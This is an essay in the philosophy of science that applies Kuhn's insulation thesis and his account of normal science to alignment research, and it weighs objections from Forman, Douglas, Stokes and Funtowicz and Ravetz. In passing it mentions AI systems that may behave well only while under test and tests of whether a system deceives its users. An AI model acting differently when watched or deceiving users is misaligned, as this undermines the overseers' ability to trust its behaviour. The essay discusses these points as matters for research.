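# Kuhn's insulation thesis and the choice of problems under a deadline in alignment research

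## Paradigms, normal science and the alignment problem

The insulation thesis is the claim that mature sciences solve problems faster than other fields partly because outsiders neither judge their work nor set their problems. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) put it forward in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Alignment research, which tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, is done under nearly opposite conditions. Many alignment researchers choose a problem because they think people will need the solution soon. Many also say, in Kuhn's terms, that their field is not yet a mature science.

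### How a science matures, in Kuhn's account

A paradigm is a solved problem, with its methods and standards, that a research community accepts as the model for further work. In "The Route to Normal Science", the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn says such an achievement needs two properties. It must be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and it must leave them plenty of problems to work on. Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's *Chemistry* had both. Later researchers extend the achievement rather than just repeat it, and Kuhn compares it to a judicial decision in the common law, which later judges apply and refine in new cases. At first the achievement covers only a few problems, and much of its appeal is the promise that the same approach will solve more.

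Normal science is research that extends an accepted paradigm without questioning it. Kuhn thought that most scientists spend their whole careers on this work, which he called mopping up. They measure known quantities more precisely, look for new places to compare theory with observation, and work out how the theory applies to neighbouring phenomena. He called their problems puzzles because the paradigm gives good reason to think them solvable. He conceded that such work has a very narrow field of view, but he thought the narrowness essential, since researchers who trust their foundations will study a small part of nature in a depth that nobody would otherwise attempt.

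A field is preparadigmatic when its schools share no paradigm and dispute its foundations. Kuhn's best example is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of what electricity was as there were important experimenters. One group took attraction and the generation of charge by friction to be fundamental, and put off studying conduction, which Gray had recently discovered. Another group thought repulsion was just as basic as attraction, and had as much trouble with conduction as the first. Others thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors, which explained conduction but left them unable to explain many cases of attraction and repulsion. Although the experimenters mostly read one another's work, they kept restating their fundamentals.

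In the early 1740s some researchers who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin worked on the jar from almost the start of his electrical research, and his success in explaining it was the best argument for his theory. He never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. The theory was accepted anyway because, on Kuhn's account, a new paradigm has to look better than its competitors but never explains all the facts.

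After that, electricians could take the foundations for granted and concentrate on narrower questions. Coulomb, for example, built special apparatus to measure the force between two point charges. Earlier experimenters had used ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb knew what to build because he already accepted that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. Kuhn places the change sometime between 1740 and 1780, and notes that electricians in that period increasingly wrote articles for one another instead of books for the learned public.

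Research done before a field has a paradigm can still be good. Kuhn insists that the members of the early schools were scientists, and one of those schools produced the Leyden jar. But the lack of a paradigm slows the field as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Thomas Kuhn*, even a single school finds it hard to progress because its members spend so much energy arguing with the other schools about fundamentals. Kuhn adds that without a paradigm, every fact about a subject looks about as relevant as every other, so researchers collect facts almost at random.

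### What alignment research would have to achieve

*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the field to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a powerful AI system that pursues its only goal, making paperclips, at everyone's expense. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at the University of California, Berkeley. Until quite recently, most academics considered the concern fringe.

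The difficulty is easiest to see in how developers train current chatbots. People compare a system's answers, and training then makes the preferred kind more likely. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*, this method is useful because people can often judge an answer more easily than they can write one. It stops working once a system does things its supervisors cannot judge. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways round this. One proposal is debate, in which a system defends its answer against a second system, often a copy of itself, and a person who could not have checked the answer directly decides which side won. Other researchers work on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, because they doubt that watching a system's behaviour can ever give enough assurance about it.

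A method that worked on today's chatbots would be only part of a solution. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) distinguishes intent alignment, which means getting a system to try to do what people intend, from a "greater alignment problem". The methods would have to work on much more powerful systems. They would also have to add little to training expense and take little away from performance, since otherwise many developers would not adopt them. Somebody would also have to detect misaligned systems that other people had built, and deal with systems that are each aligned on their own but interact badly.

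Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes alignment as a problem of "evidence of absence", in which researchers must justify great confidence that a system will not fail in certain ways, even under conditions nobody tested and even if the system may behave well only while under test. A success rate of 99.9% would be excellent in most of AI, but in alignment the other 0.1% may include a catastrophe. Navaie adopts the attitude of aviation engineers, who aim for catastrophic failures rarer than one in a billion flight hours. He does not adopt their number, because alignment lacks the accident records and well-defined kinds of failure that would make it meaningful. He also accepts that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, so his proposals concern how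 researchers document and check their claims.

It is unclear whether alignment research could have a paradigm at all. Electricians of every school could see what Franklin's Leyden jar did. Alignment researchers, by contrast, worry most about systems that nobody has built yet, and success would largely mean that bad outcomes did not happen. It is therefore hard to say what the first solved problem would look like, or how rival schools would recognise it.

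### Why practitioners call the field preparadigmatic

Dovetail is a research group that works on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is for something to be an agent with goals. Its short page *Pre-paradigmatic* defines the word as it is usually used, to mean that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. Dovetail adds that they do broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm. The electricians before Franklin were in much the same position.

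Surveys of the literature support this description. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long review, presents the field as a set of research directions that share a goal but not a methodology, whereas Kuhn's mature communities share a model of how to work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus on what counts as research in AI safety, the broader field that includes alignment. For example, many safety researchers exclude work on bias and privacy, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include.

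Standards of evidence are unsettled too. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He coded the papers alone, and the sample was so small that, by his own calculation, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The result therefore shows little more than that independent checking is uncommon.

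Alignment researchers also disagree about how far they have come. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report a survey of about 125 of them in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. According to a companion write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents generally did not believe that current work was on track to solve alignment or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Two years later some researchers had become much more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further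 progress in alignment research. The same article holds that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Researchers in a mature science seldom disagree about whether the central problem of their field is still open.

There are two reasons to be careful with the label. First, it is most common on a few online forums where alignment researchers publish, and at least one researcher who reads widely outside them reports rarely seeing it elsewhere. Second, as *AI Alignment* notes, the field's problems and methods closely follow those of machine learning. Someone who improves a training method by the ordinary standards of machine learning may already be doing normal science within machine learning's paradigm. Optimists and pessimists tend to disagree about whether such work amounts to a normal science of alignment.

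An early attempt to apply Kuhn to the field in detail is an essay written around 2022 for a graduate seminar in the philosophy of science. Its central claim is that researchers will have to reach normal science to solve alignment. The essay lists three obstacles at the time: researchers had no way to narrow down the possible research directions, they were confused about basic concepts such as agency, and the field had hardly any of the journals, courses and professorships of an organised discipline. It compares alignment researchers to the alchemists, who also sought something that did not yet exist and expected it to transform human life. It nevertheless concludes that a paradigm will probably come soon.

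About 400 people worldwide worked directly on AI safety at that time. An estimate for 2025 gives about 1,100, of whom some 600 did technical work and the rest worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Both figures are rough, and the later one rests partly on guesses from staff pages and publications. The three main machine-learning conferences also accepted more safety papers, from 9 out of 2,701 (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 out of 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. A language model sorted these papers by title and abstract, so the boundaries of the category are imprecise. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

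The newcomers have changed the field's makeup. In 2019, over half of the few safety papers had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, and by 2026 fewer than one in six did. Agent foundations was considered one of the field's three main directions around 2022, but it accounts for 27 of the 2,328 safety papers that the conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, compared with 657 on interpretability. However, theorists often publish on forums, and this count excludes that work.

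This growth is not good evidence of a paradigm. Kuhn observed that specialist journals, learned societies and a place in the curriculum usually appeared when a group first received a paradigm, but he limited the observation to the period before such things "acquired a prestige of their own". A field can now obtain conferences and training programmes because its subject is fashionable or because donors think it important, and both are true of alignment.

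### Kuhn's thesis and the deadline

Kuhn credits part of the success of mature sciences to their freedom from urgent outside demands, but alignment research faces such demands. A problem is urgent when going without a solution past some date would do harm, which is a reason to work on it. Some alignment researchers expect AI systems able to do most human intellectual work within a few years, and on that view a method developed after those systems may be of very little use.

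The history of electricity suggests that such a demand might take away researchers' freedom to postpone hard problems. Franklin's theory gave electricians reasons to perform some experiments and to skip others whose effects were secondary or too complicated. They could leave a hard phenomenon alone for decades and lose only the explanation. Alignment researchers have less freedom, because they need to understand how a very capable system would behave under untested conditions, even if that behaviour is too complicated for the available methods.

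Kuhn's thesis does not show that a deadline keeps alignment research from forming a paradigm. The thesis is about sciences that already have one, and the alignment researchers who borrow his vocabulary mostly say that their field does not. When Kuhn described how journals and societies grow up around a first paradigm, he also made an exception for medicine, technology and law, on the ground that these fields exist mainly to meet "an external social need". Alignment research exists to meet one too, so the physical sciences may be the wrong fields to compare it with.

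## What Kuhn said about insulation and progress

Kuhn (1962) himself compared scientists with doctors and engineers, in about a page of the last chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. The chapter is about why science moves steadily ahead when art, political theory and philosophy do not seem to. Part of his answer is that people tend to call a field a science when it makes obvious progress, so it is no surprise that the sciences progress. He also thought progress is easier to see in some fields than in others. Theologians and followers of Kant add to what their own school has achieved, but an outsider sees several schools disputing one another's foundations and doubts that the field as a whole has moved. A science in its normal state usually has one school, so hardly anybody questions whether its results count.

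Kuhn thought that scientific progress was more than an appearance. He credited part of it to the detailed work that a shared paradigm makes possible, and he thought that insulation from the rest of society made a scientific community even more efficient. His argument relies on a special sense of "puzzle" that he had explained earlier in the book.

### What makes a problem a puzzle

In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, the fourth chapter, Kuhn observes that scientists doing normal research usually know roughly what result to expect. Coulomb's measurements of electrical force surprised nobody, and several of his contemporaries had predicted the result. A result outside the expected range usually counts as the researcher's failure and not as a discovery about nature. The value of the information cannot explain why scientists spend years on such work. They could often get equally significant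 data by computing more tables of planetary positions, but they avoid that job because it only repeats a known procedure. Kuhn concludes that they enjoy working out how to reach an answer they can roughly predict, because this tests their skill, as a crossword does.

A problem has to meet two conditions to be a puzzle in this sense. First, it must be certain to have a solution. Kuhn gives the example of a jigsaw with pieces picked at random from two different boxes. The pieces probably cannot be put together, so failing to assemble them would be weak evidence about a person's skill, and the task is not a puzzle. He says that really pressing problems, such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles either, because they may have no solution. For Kuhn, the value of the outcome has no bearing on whether a problem is a puzzle.

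Kuhn leaves open here that cancer may have a cure and that an important problem can be a puzzle. As with the mixed jigsaw, the test is whether the people working on the problem have good grounds to expect a solution. A biochemist who asks how a particular compound blocks a particular enzyme may have such grounds, even if nobody has them for a cure.

The second condition is that rules limit both the acceptable solutions and the steps that lead to them. A child or a modern artist could make a picture by scattering jigsaw pieces over a plain background, perhaps a better one than the picture on the box, but that would not solve the puzzle. The solver has to use every piece, turn the plain sides down, and fit the pieces together without forcing them until no holes remain.

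Kuhn uses "rule" loosely, sometimes to mean an established viewpoint or a preconception. For example, someone who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light must use accepted optical theory to show that its readings are wavelengths. If the theory is too vague, or the builder has not analysed part of the apparatus, colleagues may decide that the instrument has measured nothing. In another of his examples, scientists failed throughout the first half of the eighteenth century to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances. Kuhn counts that as defining a new puzzle, not solving the old one. The profession kept Newton's law, and in 1750 one scientist worked out how to apply it successfully.

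In the moon example, "assured" means that researchers assumed Newton's laws would account for the moon because they accepted the paradigm. Nobody had proved this in advance, and researchers kept assuming it through decades of failure. Such an assumption can turn out to be wrong. Kuhn called puzzles that resist solution anomalies, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a science enters a crisis when its members lose confidence that the paradigm can solve some particularly worrying ones.

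A community with a paradigm therefore has a way to choose its problems. Kuhn says that, to a great extent, it accepts as scientific only the problems that the paradigm gives reason to think solvable. It rejects others as metaphysical, as belonging to another discipline, or as too problematic to be worth the time. These can include socially important problems that can't be stated with the paradigm's concepts and instruments. Kuhn thought such problems could be a distraction, as in some of the social sciences of his day and some of the seventeenth-century work influenced by Francis Bacon, whose followers compiled facts about everything from heat to mining. He thought normal science seems to progress so fast partly because it concentrates on solvable problems.

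### Two ways in which insulation speeds up research

In the last chapter, Kuhn says that mature scientific communities are more insulated from lay people and everyday life than any other profession. He gives two ways this helps them.

Kuhn says that scientists address their research only to colleagues, and that only colleagues evaluate it. Even the most esoteric poet or the most abstract theologian, he says, is far more concerned with lay approval than a scientist is, though the poet or theologian may care less about approval in general. Because scientists write for people who share their values and beliefs, they can take a single set of standards for granted. They do not have to worry about what another school will think, so they can finish one problem and go on to the next sooner than someone with a mixed audience.

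The audience had not always been so narrow, and Darwin still wrote *On the Origin of Species* for anybody interested in the subject. Kuhn thought that other fields turned from books to articles for colleagues, as the electricians had, once a paradigm let them leave first principles to textbook writers. By his own time, he wrote, scientists who published books were more likely to harm their professional reputations than to improve them. He agreed that the growing gulf between scientists and other people was deplorable, but thought its critics overlooked how closely it was tied to the way science advances.

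He also describes an unwritten rule against appealing to heads of state or to the general public on scientific questions. If outsiders could overrule the profession, there would be no single basis for judging solutions. He adds that if a non-professional authority chose between two paradigms, the result might still be a revolution, but not a scientific one.

The other mechanism, which Kuhn calls "even more important", concerns problem choice. An insulated scientist can concentrate on problems that there is good reason to expect to solve. He says this makes scientists unlike "the engineer, and many doctors, and most theologians", who have to choose problems because they urgently need solving, whatever tools are available. These professions put urgency before tractability, which is how likely a given effort is to solve a problem with the tools at hand. Kuhn gives no examples, but a doctor with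 a dying patient, for instance, cannot put the case off until physiologists understand the disease. He also does not explain why he includes theologians, though perhaps he was thinking of the urgent questions believers bring them.

Kuhn says that many social scientists defend their choice of problem chiefly by the social importance of solving it, and that natural scientists almost never do. His examples are the effects of racial discrimination and the causes of the business cycle. Social scientists may pick such problems themselves because they think the problems matter, without a client or patient demanding an answer. On Kuhn's reasoning they lose the same advantage, because they too have chosen a problem for a reason other than its tractability. This also applies to the many alignment researchers who choose urgent problems without being told to, and shielding them from outsiders would not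 change that.

Either mechanism can exist without the other. If a medical charity decides which disease a laboratory will study but leaves specialists to judge the results, the laboratory has expert judges but has not chosen its own problem. A philosopher may choose any problem and still have to answer critics from several other schools. Each mechanism also depends on a different condition for a puzzle. Colleagues can judge work quickly because they agree on the rules for a solution, and researchers can choose tractable problems because the paradigm gives them reason to think solutions exist.

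### Textbook training

Kuhn says that scientists' education greatly strengthens the effects of insulation. Students of music, painting and literature learn mainly from the works of other artists. Students of history, philosophy and the social sciences use textbooks, but even their elementary courses include classics and current research. They learn that people in their field have worked on an immense variety of problems and reached incompatible solutions, which students must eventually judge for themselves. Students in the natural sciences rely mainly on textbooks until they begin their own research in the third or fourth year of graduate school. They seldom read Newton or Einstein, because a textbook covers everything they need from those works more briefly and more precisely.

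Kuhn calls scientific education narrow and rigid, "probably more so than any other except perhaps in orthodox theology", but he also thought it immensely effective for solving puzzles. *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves* (Nye, 2016) describes how he had argued this at a 1959 conference at the University of Utah on identifying scientific talent. The American government was then spending heavily on science education in response to the Soviet Union's recent launch of Sputnik. Kuhn told the participants that normal research is a "highly convergent activity", which rests on a consensus that scientists acquire as students. The usual view at the conference was that creative scientists clear their minds of prejudice and diverge from accepted opinion.

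It is fairly clear how such training helps with the first mechanism, since people who have studied the same textbooks will tend to judge a solution in the same way. It also helps with the second. In a postscript that he wrote in 1969, Kuhn notes that science students often understand a chapter perfectly and still cannot solve the problems at the end of it. They succeed once they see a problem as like one that they have already solved. He thought that researchers work in the same way, and his example is a series of three problems in mechanics:

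- Galileo found that a ball rolling down a slope gains just enough speed to climb back to the same height on another slope, whatever its steepness. He learned to see the ball as like a pendulum whose whole mass is at one point.
- Huygens wanted to find the centre of oscillation of a real pendulum, whose mass is spread out. He imagined it as many of Galileo's point pendulums joined together, and then imagined releasing the joints in the middle of a swing. Each point would rise to its own height, but their common centre of gravity would rise only as high as it had been at the start.
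- Daniel Bernoulli wanted to know how fast water flows out of a hole in a tank. He treated the particles of water like Huygens's released points, and set the fall of the water's centre of gravity equal to the rise that the separate particles could achieve. The speed followed at once.

Kuhn uses the series to explain how scientists learn, but it also helps explain how they can tell that a problem is tractable. Bernoulli had reason to expect success because he could see his problem as an altered version of one Huygens had solved. Someone whose problem resembles no solved problem lacks this reason.

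Kuhn admitted that this training is not well designed to produce people who easily find a fresh approach when a paradigm fails. He thought a scientific community could tolerate this because somebody young or new to the field usually proposes the new paradigm, and the community can then adopt it over about a generation. A community with a deadline may not have that long. Kuhn also thought the members' rigidity was useful, because when people with such thorough training repeatedly fail to solve a puzzle, their failure is a sensitive sign that something is wrong with the paradigm.

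### The argument step by step

Kuhn does not set out his premises in order, and he ends the passage with a question: "Which group would one then expect to solve problems at a more rapid rate?" His reasoning can be reconstructed like this:

1. Researchers with a mature paradigm share standards for solutions, and they have good reason to think that certain problems are solvable.
2. Only colleagues who share those standards judge their work.
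3. People whose judges all share their standards can finish a problem and start another sooner than people who must satisfy judges with different standards.
4. Outsiders do not set the researchers' problems, so the researchers can choose problems that they expect to solve with the tools they have.
5. People who choose problems in this way solve them at a faster rate than equally able people who choose problems for their urgency or social importance.
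6. In other professions, outsiders have more influence on the judging of the work. Engineers, many doctors, most theologians and many social scientists also more often choose problems for their urgency or importance.
7. So insulated sciences solve problems at a faster rate than these other fields.

The words "equally able" were added to the fifth premise because, without them, the difference in speed might come from the people and not from how they choose their problems.

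The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which is close to simple arithmetic. Suppose two groups of ten researchers are equally able and have equally good methods, and each researcher spends a year on one problem. If each problem has an 80% chance of being solved in the first group and a 20% chance in the second, the first group can expect to solve eight problems and the second two, because the first group picked easier problems.

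The conclusion is therefore about how many problems a field solves, not how much the solutions are worth. The second group would have achieved more if each of its solutions were worth more than four times as much as each of the first group's. This did not trouble Kuhn, because he was trying to explain scientific progress, and he calls the solved problem the unit of scientific achievement. For somebody who needs one particular problem solved, such as a patient or the user of a dangerous machine, solving other problems quickly matters only if those solutions eventually help.

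The third premise is plausible but harder to check. Kuhn gives no figures in the passage for how fast any field solves problems, and such figures would be difficult to produce because people would first have to agree on what counts as one problem in physics and one in medicine. In the same chapter he says that scientific communities need "vastly more study" and that only very tentative generalisations are possible. He ends the 1969 postscript by calling for comparative studies of communities in science and in other fields. It is reasonable to treat the insulation thesis as a hypothesis that he found convincing but did not test.

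### Limits that Kuhn set himself

Kuhn says that the insulation of science "has never been complete" and that he is discussing matters of degree. So one physicist who took up a problem because a government wanted it solved would not refute him. He would expect only that a more insulated field solves problems faster than an otherwise similar but less insulated one.

The thesis also covers only fields that already have a paradigm, because the paradigm makes insulation both possible and useful. A field without one would gain little from shutting out the public and refusing outside requests, because its members would still lack common standards and good grounds for saying which problems are solvable. Kuhn treats insulation as partly an effect of the paradigm, since he says a paradigm can insulate a community from important problems that cannot be turned into puzzles.

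In the 1969 postscript Kuhn changed his description of how a field matures. He now thought that every scientific community has a paradigm of some kind, including the rival schools of the early period. When a field matures, its paradigm becomes one that "identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution", and guarantees that a really clever researcher will succeed. This makes little difference to the insulation thesis, because the benefits still depend on a paradigm that provides puzzles.

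Kuhn says in the preface that, apart from occasional asides, he does not discuss technological progress or outside social and economic conditions, although such conditions can help turn a minor discrepancy into a crisis. He did not expect a full treatment to change his main theses, but he called the role of outside factors minor only for the problems he discusses in the book. According to Nye, he wrote in 1968 that the greatest challenge for historians of science was to combine the study of scientific ideas with the study of the society around them.

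### What the thesis does not claim

The insulation thesis differs from value-freedom, the ideal that scientists should keep their moral and political values out of their judgement of evidence. An epidemiologist who carefully counts the deaths in an epidemic can meet that ideal while working on a very urgent problem. Kuhn's insulated scientists also have values. He lists accuracy and simplicity among those that scientific communities share, and mentions that a community may also hold that science should be socially useful. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* he adds that the desire to be useful is one reason people become scientists and helps determine which problems they later work on. He claims only that someone working on a normal research problem is almost never doing anything useful at that moment.

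Academic freedom is also different from insulation. It protects individual scholars from punishment for what they teach and publish, and a philosophy department can have it in full even if every professor belongs to a different school. Insulation in Kuhn's sense belongs to a community, whose members may have rather little freedom. The community discourages them from working on problems it does not recognise as scientific. When the community adopts a new paradigm, members who will not accept the change lose their place in the profession, and their former colleagues ignore their work.

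The thesis also does not say that unconditional funding will make researchers progress quickly. Such funding removes one kind of outside demand, but it does not give a field common standards or problems that its members can expect to solve. It may not be necessary either. Nye notes that Kuhn wrote his book in the heyday of American public support for science, after the Second World War and Sputnik. Taxpayers were paying for much of the research, and the government had its own reasons for wanting it. That is compatible with the thesis as long as the government lets scientists choose the particular problems and judge one another's solutions.

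## Objections to the insulation thesis

Few of Kuhn's critics deny that mature sciences solve problems quickly, but some doubt that insulation is the reason, and others think the number of solved problems is the wrong thing to count. It is also unclear whether the physicists of Kuhn's own time were insulated at all, since the armed forces paid for so much of their work.

### Whether insulation comes first

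Kuhn says that scientists can choose solvable problems because outsiders do not set their problems for them. Perhaps they can choose solvable problems simply because their field has some. A field with many solvable problems keeps producing results, and people who see results tend to trust the field and leave it alone, while researchers with little to show have to keep explaining themselves. In that case physicists are insulated because they succeed, and criminologists would solve problems no faster if the public left them alone too.

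The history of physics gives this objection some support. *Pure Science and the Problem of Progress* (Douglas 2014) describes how British researchers chose problems in the 1830s. William Whewell studied the tides partly because people drowned when boats landed at the wrong time. John Herschel studied the earth's magnetism partly to improve navigation, and Charles Babbage wanted to build calculating machines because errors in printed tables could lead to deaths. They cited these practical problems when they asked for public money, and they did not separate pure from applied science, although Newton's mechanics had by then been a paradigm for more than a century.

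The campaign for independence from practical demands came later. In 1883 the American physicist Henry Rowland complained in a speech called "A Plea for Pure Science" that newspapers confused science with telegraphs and electric lights. He wanted larger university endowments, lighter teaching and more research assistants. Physicists therefore had a paradigm long before they had much insulation of the kind Kuhn describes.

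Kuhn could reply that the tides were a good puzzle. Newton's theory gave Whewell reason to expect a solution, and sailors' need for one did not make it harder to find. Success and insulation may also cause each other. A paradigm gives a community solvable problems, solving them earns the community some independence, and its members can then refuse the unsolvable problems that outsiders would like them to try.

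Kuhn's main evidence for the insulation thesis is a comparison of natural scientists with doctors, engineers and social scientists, whose problems may be harder. This objection doesn't refute the thesis, but it does undermine that evidence. A fair test would compare two fields with equally solvable problems and different degrees of insulation, or one field before and after it became insulated, and Kuhn made neither comparison.

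### Counting solutions

A critic can accept Kuhn's premises and still object to counting solutions without weighing them. Douglas thinks solved problems are a poor measure of progress even apart from their value, because researchers in a scientific revolution drop some of the old problems along with the old theory. Chemists before Lavoisier tried to explain why metals are shiny and easy to hammer, and chemists after him set the question aside. Kuhn knew this, and Douglas argues that it left him unable to say clearly how science advances across a revolution. She proposes that science progresses when people become better able to predict, control or intervene in the world. Revolutions replace theories, but she can think of no such ability that one has taken away, with the possible exception of astrological prediction, if it ever worked.

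Douglas thinks Kuhn overlooked this measure because he inherited a sharp distinction between pure and applied science. James Conant, the Harvard president who brought Kuhn into the history of science, accepted the distinction, and during the 1940s many scientists treated doubts about it as a step towards Soviet planning. She argues that nobody can draw the line, because university scientists do applied work, industrial scientists do pure research, and attempts to apply a theory have sometimes produced a better theory. Her history explains why the idea of an insulated science appealed to Kuhn, but it is not evidence that he was wrong, since people can come to a true belief because it is fashionable.

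Douglas does not think her own measure is good enough either, because by that measure a new pathogen for killing part of the human population would count as progress. She concludes that people have to ask which knowledge would make society better. The philosopher Philip Kitcher developed an ideal of this kind, which he called well-ordered science. Research is well ordered when its priorities match those that representative citizens would choose after learning what the sciences could offer and listening to one another's needs. By that standard, a community can solve puzzles very quickly and still be working on the wrong ones.

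Kuhn could accept most of this and add that knowing which results one wants doesn't settle which problems will lead to them. Kitcher's citizens might rank a cure for Alzheimer's disease first, and the quickest route to it might go through problems in protein chemistry that none of them would have thought to mention. They would have to ask scientists which problems those were, and the answer would depend on tractability. Douglas also concedes that her measure is hard to quantify, so it can't show that insulated fields add to human abilities more slowly than other fields do.

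This reply assumes there is time for the indirect route, but there may not be if the citizens need the cure by a fixed date.

### Military money in physics

In 1947 the sociologist Edward Shils described an ideal, shared by many scientists, that government grants should change how much research universities do, while scientists alone decide its direction. The historian Paul Forman later argued that American physics after the Second World War was nothing like this ideal. The armed forces paid for much of the research, and in his account their money changed which problems physicists worked on, although the physicists believed they were following their own interests. If Forman is right, Kuhn's premise that outsiders do not set the problems of a mature science was false of physics, the field Kuhn had trained in, when he was writing.

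The armed forces paid for a great deal of scientific and engineering work. Colonel Raymond Isenson directed the US Department of Defense's *Project Hindsight* (1969), a study of the research behind modern weapons. He estimated from spending figures that the department directly or indirectly employed about 26% of the country's scientific and engineering talent in 1965, and that this share had hardly changed for several years. He also recommended that the department use research grants to guide able people into subjects of military importance.

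*Department of Defense R&D in the University* (1974) drew on a review of 111 defence contracts and grants at Stanford to argue that standards from outside the scientific community heavily influenced which projects went ahead. It said this might be proper in industry or government but was incompatible with a university's duty to protect the search for truth.

One reply is that physicists could take military money and still be judged only by other physicists, because an admiral who pays for a laboratory does not referee its papers. But this does not show that their choice of problems would be insulated from the military, and Kuhn thought problem choice was more important.

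A better reply is that a funder can choose an area of research and let scientists choose the particular problems. Isenson's teams found four groups of scientific advances that many weapons depended on: information and filter theory, the components of inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, though the people who guided it knew in detail what was holding up the engineers. Forman could answer that choosing the area settles most of what physicists will learn about nature. That seems right, but it is compatible with Kuhn's claim about speed, because a scientist working in rocket propulsion or solid-state physics could still pick a problem that looked solvable.

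Kuhn's picture may fit some periods better than others. He also argued that progress comes from a tension between tradition and innovation. According to *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024), that argument assumed isolated disciplines, so it need not hold for today's collaborative and interdisciplinary research. The same doubt applies to his claim that scientists are judged by peers who share their training, since a physicist and a biologist working on one project have not studied the same textbooks. Mody (2018) associates Forman with the claim that technology and applied research gained cultural primacy over basic science after about 1980, but doubts that this explains why a leading history journal turned towards engineering at that time.

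### Useful problems that lead to theory

Louis Pasteur's work fits poorly with Kuhn's contrast between choosing a problem because it is tractable and choosing it because it is urgent. He worked on the spoiling of fermented drinks and on infectious disease, both pressing practical problems, and in doing so helped to found microbiology.

In 1997 the political scientist Donald Stokes built a scheme around the example of Pasteur. It classifies research by whether the researcher wants to understand something fundamental and whether they have a use in mind. Niels Bohr wanted to understand the atom and had no use in mind, whereas Thomas Edison wanted a product and did not pursue the theory behind it. Pasteur wanted both, and Stokes called such work use-inspired basic research. Such work is a problem for the view that a field has to give up usefulness to make fast theoretical progress.

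Kuhn's argument doesn't imply that a useful problem must be a hard one, and Pasteur had good methods for the problems he took. But Pasteur's example does change what insulation is good for. He listened to brewers and winemakers, so he was not insulated in any ordinary sense. The important thing was his freedom to turn down a question he had no means of answering, and a researcher can have that freedom without ignoring outsiders.

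Douglas thinks Stokes conceded too much to the old distinction between basic and applied research. Stokes defined basic research by its aim of widening the understanding of a field, and Douglas asks what applied research does not do the same. Applying a theory to a new case is seldom straightforward, and the attempt sometimes changes the theory. If so, researchers can learn something general from almost any urgent problem. But they will learn less from some problems than from others. Researchers who lack the right tools for a problem are like someone attempting Kuhn's jigsaw with pieces from two different boxes, and when they fail they learn little about why.

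Douglas also describes a First World War contest between engineers and academic scientists. The US Navy had brought in Edison and a team of engineers to work on detecting submarines. George Ellery Hale, who wanted to demonstrate the value of academic science, created the National Research Council, and its scientists worked on the same problem. The result was a draw. This is only one case, and since both groups had the same problem, it does not show who chooses problems better. It does suggest that academic scientists lose much of their advantage over engineers when somebody else picks the problem, as Kuhn would predict.

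### Judging research when a decision cannot wait

Kuhn thought that scientists solve problems sooner when everyone who judges a solution shares their standards. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argued that this arrangement is wrong for science in which the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, the stakes are high and a decision is urgent. They called such work post-normal science, in contrast to Kuhn's normal science, and said that the people a decision affects should help judge the quality of the research behind it, as part of an "extended peer community".

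Suppose a government must decide this year whether to close a fishery, but biologists need another ten years to settle how many fish there are. The biologists can agree on the best available model. Fishermen may know that the survey ships never visit the places where the fish now gather, and they may care much more than the biologists about avoiding a mistaken closure. If only biologists judge the model, they will agree sooner, but their agreement may be less reliable, and it will reflect their own view of whether it is worse to close the fishery by mistake or to leave it open by mistake.

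Kuhn's defenders can say that Funtowicz and Ravetz are talking about a different activity. Funtowicz and Ravetz accepted that specialists should judge solutions to ordinary puzzles, and Kuhn's thesis concerns the rate at which specialists solve those puzzles. The two views conflict only where one piece of research has to serve both as a contribution to a discipline and as advice for a decision. This is common in alignment research. For example, testing whether a new AI system will deceive its users is research, and the developer may use the result a week later to decide whether to release the system.

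Some evidence also suggests that colleagues can be poor judges. Isenson's teams studied a sample of important scientific contributions by people their contemporaries did not regard as the recognised experts. Typically, the researcher and the experts knew about each other's work but disagreed strongly about the approach that later proved useful, and the researcher then left the group and found money elsewhere. Isenson concluded that every field needs several competing sources of funds. This remedy differs from an extended peer community because it gives a dissenting scientist a second set of expert judges and leaves lay people out.

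### Polanyi's defence of scientific autonomy

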